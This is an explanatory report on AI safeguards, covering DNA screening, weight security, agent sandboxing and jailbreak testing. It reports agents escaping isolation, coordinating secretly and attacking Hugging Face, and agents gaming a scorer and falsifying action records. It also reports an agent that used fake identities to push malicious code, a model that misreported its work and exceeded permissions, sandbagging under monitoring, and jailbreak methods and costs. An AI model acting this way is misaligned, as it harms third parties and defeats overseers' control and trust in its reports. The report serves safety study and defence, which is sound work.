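In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND defined five security levels, each based on the strongest kind of attacker that the developer could probably stop.

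| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
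| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers tend to describe their security in their own terms, so matching it to these levels takes some judgement. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That falls slightly short of level 3, which covers insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's numbers. The September 2025 version of its safety framework recommends level 2 for its first biological threshold and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations apply to models that reach the thresholds, so they don't show which level the company meets.

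Outsiders can't easily check these defences, because publishing them in detail would help attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Until that protection is in place, trusted-access programmes can control which customers use a dangerous model, but a determined state may be able to steal its weights.

A competitor can also copy many of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to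 the copy. A classifier that looks for dangerous topics would miss most of this copying, so Anthropic has to detect it from behaviour across thousands of accounts. Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use.

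## Barriers outside the AI system

Once someone has stolen, copied or downloaded a model, its developer has no control over what they do with it. But a model's answers are only part of what an attacker needs. A biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill, and a cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that nobody has fixed. Governments, suppliers and software makers can make these harder to get, whichever model the attacker used.

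The Frontier Model Forum calls barriers outside the AI system "societal safeguards." It expects them to be especially important as models become cheaper to train, because one company's safeguards may become obsolete when other developers release similar models without any. A DNA manufacturer's checks also still apply when a jailbreak gets past a classifier.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that build it to a requested sequence, and some now make it in their own laboratories with benchtop machines. Someone who wants to make a virus but has no sample of it would need such DNA, so a supplier has a chance to stop them. Scientists first synthesised poliovirus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations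 developed screening software a few years later.

Suppliers screen both the DNA order and the customer. Software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Under the US government's voluntary guidance, described in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR (the US health department's office for emergency preparedness), suppliers verify that each recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer. The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, and its order would match the list just as a criminal's would.

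### Who has to screen

Screening is becoming compulsory for part of the US market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with a limited exception for offline use.

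Under the 2024 framework that this policy replaced, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. Now NIST will maintain the list of sequences and red-team both the software and the suppliers. The government can cut off a violator's funding immediately and deny it new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"), reports other gaps that scientists have pointed out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer trade-ins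 for the many older machines in use, but don't have to. She also said that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the policy real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

Congress could extend screening to the whole US market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write the regulations. The House has a separate bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027, with rules to follow within a year. Major US manufacturers support a law for the whole market. They have a commercial reason to, since firms that screen currently compete with firms that save money by not screening. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials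 also called for mandatory screening in an open letter that GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported in June.

In the UK and the EU, screening still seems to depend on voluntary checks. As of mid-2026, no country had passed a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen, according to *s3741 and the art of not dying of*, a blog post about the Senate bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that both the UK and the EU have initiatives under way. Hopkins also argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply with them to sell to US customers. So far that incentive applies only to suppliers that want federally funded customers.

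### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software. This is the reason for giving defenders early access to strong models, as in Anthropic's cyber programme.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and test a fix that every user then has to install. The head start helps only to the extent that this happens before attackers get a comparable model.

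Suppose a group of programs contains 1,000 serious flaws. Defenders use a model to find 800, the maintainers fix 600, and 70 percent of users install each fix. The defenders have found 80 percent of the flaws but removed only 42 percent of the exposure (0.6 × 0.7). Risk could fall by even less, because an attacker may need only one flaw to get in. The number of machines with the fixes installed would therefore be a better measure of success than the number of flaws found.

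Early access may also not reach the people who need it most. The kinds of small businesses that Kimi K3 could already attack often have no security team to apply for a trusted-access programme or act on what a model finds. They depend on their software vendors to find flaws and send out fixes automatically.

A software fix can be copied to a million computers at almost no cost, so better AI can speed up cyber defence as well as attack. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that biological defence can't keep pace in the same way because it depends on physical infrastructure. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

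### Nine defences and six kinds of attacker

In August 2026, RAND published a plan for combining barriers against AI-aided biological weapons, with Steph Guerra as lead author. Axios covered it that month as a roadmap. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the plan considers only extreme events, about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one.

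The report proposes nine overlapping defences. Axios says they aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. Guerra and colleagues argue that no single defence is enough because different attackers respond to different things. They describe six kinds of attacker, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biological research is nearly as advanced as America's.

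A lone attacker with little training depends on other people for information and materials, so cutting these off may be enough to prevent an attack. A state can train its own scientists and make its own DNA, and other countries mostly can't block its programme. But its leaders have a lot to lose, so other governments can try to deter them by threatening punishment or by making an attack less likely to work. RAND treats public-health preparedness as a form of deterrence because an enemy has less to gain from starting an outbreak if the target country can detect it early and vaccinate people quickly.

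The hardest group to stop may be one with plenty of money and an ideology that makes it indifferent to punishment. RAND's analysis suggests that well-funded groups are hard to block and ideological ones are hard to deter. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center, also published in August, argues that traditional deterrence is becoming less adequate as AI and cheaper DNA synthesis give new actors abilities that only state programmes used to have.

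RAND also recommends pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. An AI company might see a few blocked questions about a virus, and a supplier might see one odd order, neither of which would mean much alone. If each organisation wrongly flagged one harmless customer in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only one in a million. The real figure would be much higher because both could easily flag the same working virologist. Pooling would also require companies to share information about customers who have mostly done nothing wrong.

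The plan could also slow medical research by restricting open tools and data. Drug companies already keep much of their biological data private, so Guerra is more concerned about what universities and research institutes release. She suggests tiered access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets most open to misuse. As with the AI companies' own programmes for biologists, the difficulty is that someone has to decide who counts as legitimate.

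### Can these barriers justify open weights?

If barriers outside the model were strong enough, a developer could argue that publishing the model's weights would add little danger. The argument is most plausible for biological attacks by individuals, because individuals depend on suppliers. It is also somewhat plausible for states, which would gain less from an open model than a beginner would.

The barriers would have to be very good to make up for a large increase in knowledge. Suppose that, without AI, one would-be attacker in 100 could work out how to make a weapon, and that an open model raises this to ten in 100. If getting the materials is no harder than before, ten times as many people will have both the knowledge and the materials. To cancel the increase, supply checks would have to stop nine in ten of the people who could otherwise have got the materials.

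The numbers are invented, but the knowledge barrier does seem to be weakening. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

Supply checks are a long way from stopping nine in ten attempts. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) describe the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would both screen and pass. The share of attempts stopped could be higher or lower, because suppliers differ in size and attackers don't choose them at random. Sentinel Bio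 also wants policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are weak.

| Barrier | When it could be in place |
|---|---|
| Screening for federally funded buyers in the US | October 2027 |
| US rules for every supplier | Around early 2028, if Congress and the Commerce Department keep to NTI's timetable |
| Sentinel Bio's targets for suppliers | 2030 |
| The hardest of RAND's nine defences | After August 2030, if work began when the report came out |

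Even this timetable is mostly American, and ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. A developer relying on outside barriers would need separate ones for biology and hacking, because a general-purpose model that is good at one is often good at the other.

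Developers are releasing capable open-weight models now, years before most of these barriers could be ready. Nobody can recall the weights if a barrier proves weaker than expected or a government cuts the barrier's funding. A developer should therefore wait to rely on DNA screening until it covers private buyers and has passed realistic tests, rather than count on a policy that governments have only announced.

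The outside barriers in place at the end of 2026 are too incomplete to justify being the first to publish a model that could substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon. A developer might reply that releasing a model adds little risk if a similar one is already public. This is reasonable when the two models really are similar, but the argument doesn't depend on outside barriers, and it doesn't support being the first to release a more dangerous model.

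## Safeguards on agents that act against instructions

DNA screening, trusted-access programmes and misuse classifiers are meant to stop people who want to cause harm. But an agent can also take a harmful action itself while working for someone who wants no harm. Suppose a company asks an agent to make its payroll program faster, and the agent switches off a security check that was slowing it down. The company would pass any identity check, and a misuse classifier would not flag the request.

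Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues a goal, or uses a method, that its developers did not intend. This can happen without any plan to escape human control. In the main incidents of 2026, agents broke rules while trying to finish a task they had been given. Misalignment can also cause harm before a model is released, or even if it never is, because developers run large numbers of agents during training and testing.

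### Limiting, watching and stopping an agent

Developers usually begin by limiting what an agent can reach. One way is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The payroll agent would work there on a copy of the program, so a mistake couldn't change anyone's pay. Narrow permissions limit the agent further, for example by letting it read the program but not the employees' bank details. A sandbox with no outside connections would be safest, but agents often need outside resources, such as other software, and every connection is a possible way out.

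Some actions have to affect the real world eventually. The company could require a person to approve the new payroll program before the agent installs it. Approval works only if the person understands the change and doesn't get so many requests that they stop reading them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. The second model either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it.

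Monitoring covers what the agent does between approvals. Security software can watch network traffic, and another model can read the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. An alert helps little unless someone can stop the agent in time. Stopping one program is easy, but thousands of agents are harder to stop, especially if they have left files or opened accounts elsewhere.

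Developers also run alignment tests before release. They give the model tasks in which breaking a rule would help it succeed, and count how often it breaks the rule. A good result is evidence that the model tends to follow rules, whereas a sandbox should limit the damage even if it doesn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

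### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The company had switched off its cyber classifiers for the test and was relying mainly on isolation. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

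The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| What OpenAI relied on | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for each agent | Agents left messages for one another through a shared software service | It removed the service from this environment and now requires stronger isolation for risky work |
| No direct internet access | Agents used unknown flaws in the same service to get online | It put two independent layers of network controls around risky work |
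| Security monitoring | Tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack | It is extending monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and tests |
| Staff who could stop a test | Staff let the test continue in June and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | Staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

The isolation failed largely because two protections shared a weakness, as layers of classifiers can. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but every agent could use the same service to install software. The agents used that service both to reach the internet and to leave each other messages.

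OpenAI had also missed several warnings. In May an agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Later that month, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online without permission. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July agent activity overloaded the service and crashed it. Responders took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control. When OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and the agents were online again the next day.

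OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after they had set off another alert by breaking into OpenAI's own research systems.

### Why hundreds of agents joined in

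OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. They joined because they expected it to help the group, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

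Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, while METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so their answers would probably have passed. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

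Some of the tendency to act against instructions came from training. Models can find unintended ways to score well, which developers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that probing of off-limits systems had become more common as the run went on.

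METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigations to examine root causes and whether the fixes address them, which could take weeks or months. METR had far too much material for people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. It saw no sign that Sol's analysis was deceptive but couldn't rule it out.

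### Would the new safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI shut down the research model and wrote in August that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under stricter safety and security requirements. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists that company's changes, including replacing the affected credentials and making sure serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

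OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses for Codex could also cut the models' tendency to attack off-limits systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 percent of the earlier rate. Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

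These results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough at this scale. If the safeguards cut the share of agents that would attack from one in 100 to one in 10,000 (invented numbers), a test with 50,000 agents would still produce about five attackers. One of them could start a message board and draw in others.

An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome either, since staff had already seen one in June and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule may therefore matter more than the better detection, because it puts the burden on staff to show that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

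In October, METR's "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" identified gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in July. OpenAI wrote in "How we detect frontier model misalignment" that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### AISI's own incident

A few days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests were targeting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

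The worst incident involved an agent that tried to get an open-source project to accept malicious code. The agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

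Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. There were too few runs to tell much about how the models compare in general. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had not told them to leave real people alone. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

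The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They did not act sooner because nothing was monitoring the test itself as it ran.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and is building finer controls into its simulated networks. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. These checks take little effort and, judging by both incidents, could remove one of the main triggers for agents acting against instructions. They would help less outside tests, because people will often give agents impossible tasks without knowing it.

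AISI, like OpenAI, was testing models with some safeguards switched off, and it knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Both incidents are mainly evidence about the risk inside organisations that test or develop advanced models. Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping sandboxes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

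### A model that failed its release test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after finding it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The company planned to release a more capable successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in late September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These weaknesses are worse together, because a user may not find out that an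 agent has exceeded its instructions if the agent misreports what it did.

This is a clear case of a test affecting a decision. OpenAI held the model back despite having a commercial reason to release it, since it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. The improvement from Sol to Astra did not carry over to this next model, which is why a developer has to repeat alignment tests for every version.

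OpenAI both set the standard and decided whether the model met it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's view that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which gives outsiders little idea of what the standard was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company with less money or a closer competitor might have decided differently on the same results.

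Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent harm from a model's internal use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was never meant for customers. OpenAI has addressed this for Astra and similar models by adding an alignment test that can block even internal use.

### Microsoft's draft rule on shutdown

Developers can also write down how an agent should behave and train it to act that way. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control"). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and it requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

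An agent that followed this last rule would have given up on an impossible ExploitGym task. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so for now the rule is not evidence of how any Microsoft model behaves. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft could test the rule by giving a model impossible tasks with a forbidden shortcut and counting how often it stops, or by ordering it to shut down halfway through a job. Training the model to pass may be harder than writing the rule. OpenAI also wanted its models to stay within bounds, but parts of its training rewarded them for getting around obstacles. A company that adopts such a rule would have to find and fix the training tasks that reward breaking it. It would still need a way to stop an agent from outside, in case the training fails.

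### Why it is hard to know when these safeguards are enough

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently than it would in real work. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises 90 percent of tests and follows the rules in all of those. In 10,000 tests, it would break the rules about ten times, all in the 1,000 tests it didn't recognise. The developer would estimate a rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the estimate's margin of error but would not correct the underestimate.

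Conversely, a model that mistakes a real network for a simulation might do things there that it would otherwise avoid. AISI does not yet know when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and its evidence so far is mixed. If the agent thought the project's maintainer was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people, though the maintainer would have been in the same danger.

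The Hugging Face incident shows that agents' beliefs about a test can strongly affect their behaviour. Agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, and METR found falsified records of actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The examples it found were small trials, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. So they are weaker evidence that a model would deliberately mislead its developers, but they show that developers can't always trust an agent's record of its own actions.

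Developers can check a model's chain of thought for written reasoning about how it will be graded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming". This method misses any such reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in ordinary alignment tests, but a developer can be less confident that a good result is real when the model is harder to monitor. The system card acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

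Developers also haven't agreed on how much misbehaviour is too much. They would first have to agree on what to count. AISI's 19 actions came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, so a developer could reasonably count them as one serious incident or as 19 violations. Even a low rate may be unacceptable for a widely used agent. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, one serious violation per million tasks means one a day on average.

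In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but outsiders had no common threshold to check them against. OpenAI is drawing up internal triggers based on severity, which would cover behaviour such as attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

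Until developers have better alignment tests, they have good reason to rely more on isolation and narrow permissions. A red team can try to break out of a sandbox without working out what a model believes about the test, but it has to be at least as good at finding flaws as the agents the sandbox will hold. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company is now developing tools that use its own models to look for such flaws before agents do.

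## Testing whether a safeguard holds

When a red team fails to break out of a sandbox, the sandbox may be strong, or the team may not have tried hard enough. The same doubt applies to a classifier or a trained refusal. In February 2025, AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposed five steps for testing such safeguards.

### From a requirement to a decision

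The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. If its usage policy forbids customers to use a model for cyberattacks, for example, AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning that rule for customers into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

These assumptions determine what counts as a failure. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. By that standard, a tester would have to get help with a whole project, rather than one dangerous answer, to defeat the safeguards. But if one answer could remove an attacker's hardest obstacle, safeguards that pass this test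 might still fail in practice.

The second step is to describe the safeguards. AISI sorts them into system safeguards (such as classifiers), access safeguards (which keep attackers from using the system), and maintenance safeguards (which keep the other two working over time). It leaves out security against theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence. It can hire a red team to attack the safeguards together or separately, test them with a fixed set of dangerous requests, or have other AI systems search for attacks. AISI recommends that outsiders collect some of this evidence or review what the developer has collected.

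The fourth step is to plan how to repeat the tests after release, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. In the last step, the developer argues from the evidence and the plan that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI suggests showing this argument to outside reviewers and publishing a version with the sensitive details removed.

The five steps do not include a pass mark. Each developer writes its own requirement, so two companies could follow every step and accept very different levels of protection. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report, and its own leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

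### Who should do the attacking

The Frontier Model Forum points out that red-teaming differs from testing with a fixed set of prompts because a red team can change its approach after each refusal. Real attackers can do the same. But a red team's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence that real attackers would fail, unless the team is at least as capable as they are.

A red team needs both subject expertise and skill at bypassing safeguards. In comments on draft US government guidance, CDT (2024), a technology policy nonprofit, recommended including subject experts and teaching red teams common ways to bypass safeguards. Biologists who have never jailbroken a model may give up too early, and a team without a biologist may count a confident but useless answer as a success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that for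 some models, jailbreaking expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

The team also needs enough time. One system that AISI tested took more than seven hours of expert work to break, so a team that stopped after five hours would have reported no universal jailbreak. Pay affects how testers use that time, because an hourly wage is the same whether or not an attack works, while a bounty rewards only success. But if the bounty is small, the most skilled people may not enter, and an unclaimed prize is then weak evidence that the safeguard holds.

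Giving testers the right access is difficult because they need more than one version of the system. They should attack the version customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards. SecureBio also asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what someone could do after getting past them. A company would normally ban an account that sent hundreds of dangerous requests, so if it exempts testers from bans, its safeguards will look weaker than they are in use.

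### Four measures of strength

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that the safeguard blocks. On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure depends on who chose the attacks. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, and they are a fairer check of whether Astra resists new attacks.

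The share blocked also doesn't account for retries. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore runs another test in which an attacker model reads Astra's replies and adjusts its next attempt. When the attacker is allowed *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. It did better than earlier models on this test too.

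A second measure is the number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. It accounts for attackers' adaptation and is easier to relate to a real attacker's effort. But it depends on which experts did the work and does not cover people who copy a finished jailbreak. Testers also define "universal jailbreak" differently. FAR.AI requires an attack to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. AISI looks for answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

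Testers can also measure the quality of the answers an attack produces, because a model may comply with a dangerous request but give advice that is wrong or too vague to use. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product. Anthropic and some of its partners have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could make such disputes easier to settle. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and takes into account how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how widely.

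AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that its measure of compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information a model gives is accurate or whether a novice could understand it.

None of these measures would penalise a model that refused everything, so testers also count refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI tested Astra's biology refusals without the separate classifiers. The share of the most severe prompts that got an unsafe response fell from 5.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2 percent for Astra, but refusals of harmless biology prompts doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. Biologists might notice that increase, though most users would not. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall.

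### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they had become much harder to find in some. It attacked the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke through the first model's safeguards in ten minutes, using an already public weakness. The second model's safeguards took more than seven hours to break, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

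That is about a fortyfold increase, but it compares only two models, in the domain that companies defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads a red team at AISI, put the time at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said open-weight models were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems even in biology.

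A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more. A capable model with weak monitoring may be easier to attack, because an attacker can converse with it in a language or code that the monitor can't interpret.

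AISI has not published a comparable pair of figures since. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May 2026 that ran in The Star under that title, reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This suggests that some companies' cyber defences are catching up with their biological ones, but it is only one result on one product, and the article doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal.

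Expert hours may also become a less informative measure of how hard a safeguard is to break as people automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an attack mainly requires computing power rather than an expert's time.

FAR.AI measures a safeguard's strength by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 it published results from an automated toolkit that combined known jailbreaking methods in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with the toolkit could get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested for $58, or on cyberattacks alone for $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. The toolkit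 found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These figures are for a low-effort attacker using one set of tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. It says a model with no universal jailbreak in the test is "not certified secure". Fable 5 is an example, as Anthropic had to add a classifier in 2026 to block a jailbreak that someone else had found. The comparison between models is more useful than the dollar amounts because all four faced the same attacks. An attacker who can choose any of them will probably choose the cheapest to break.

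### What 300 clean trials prove

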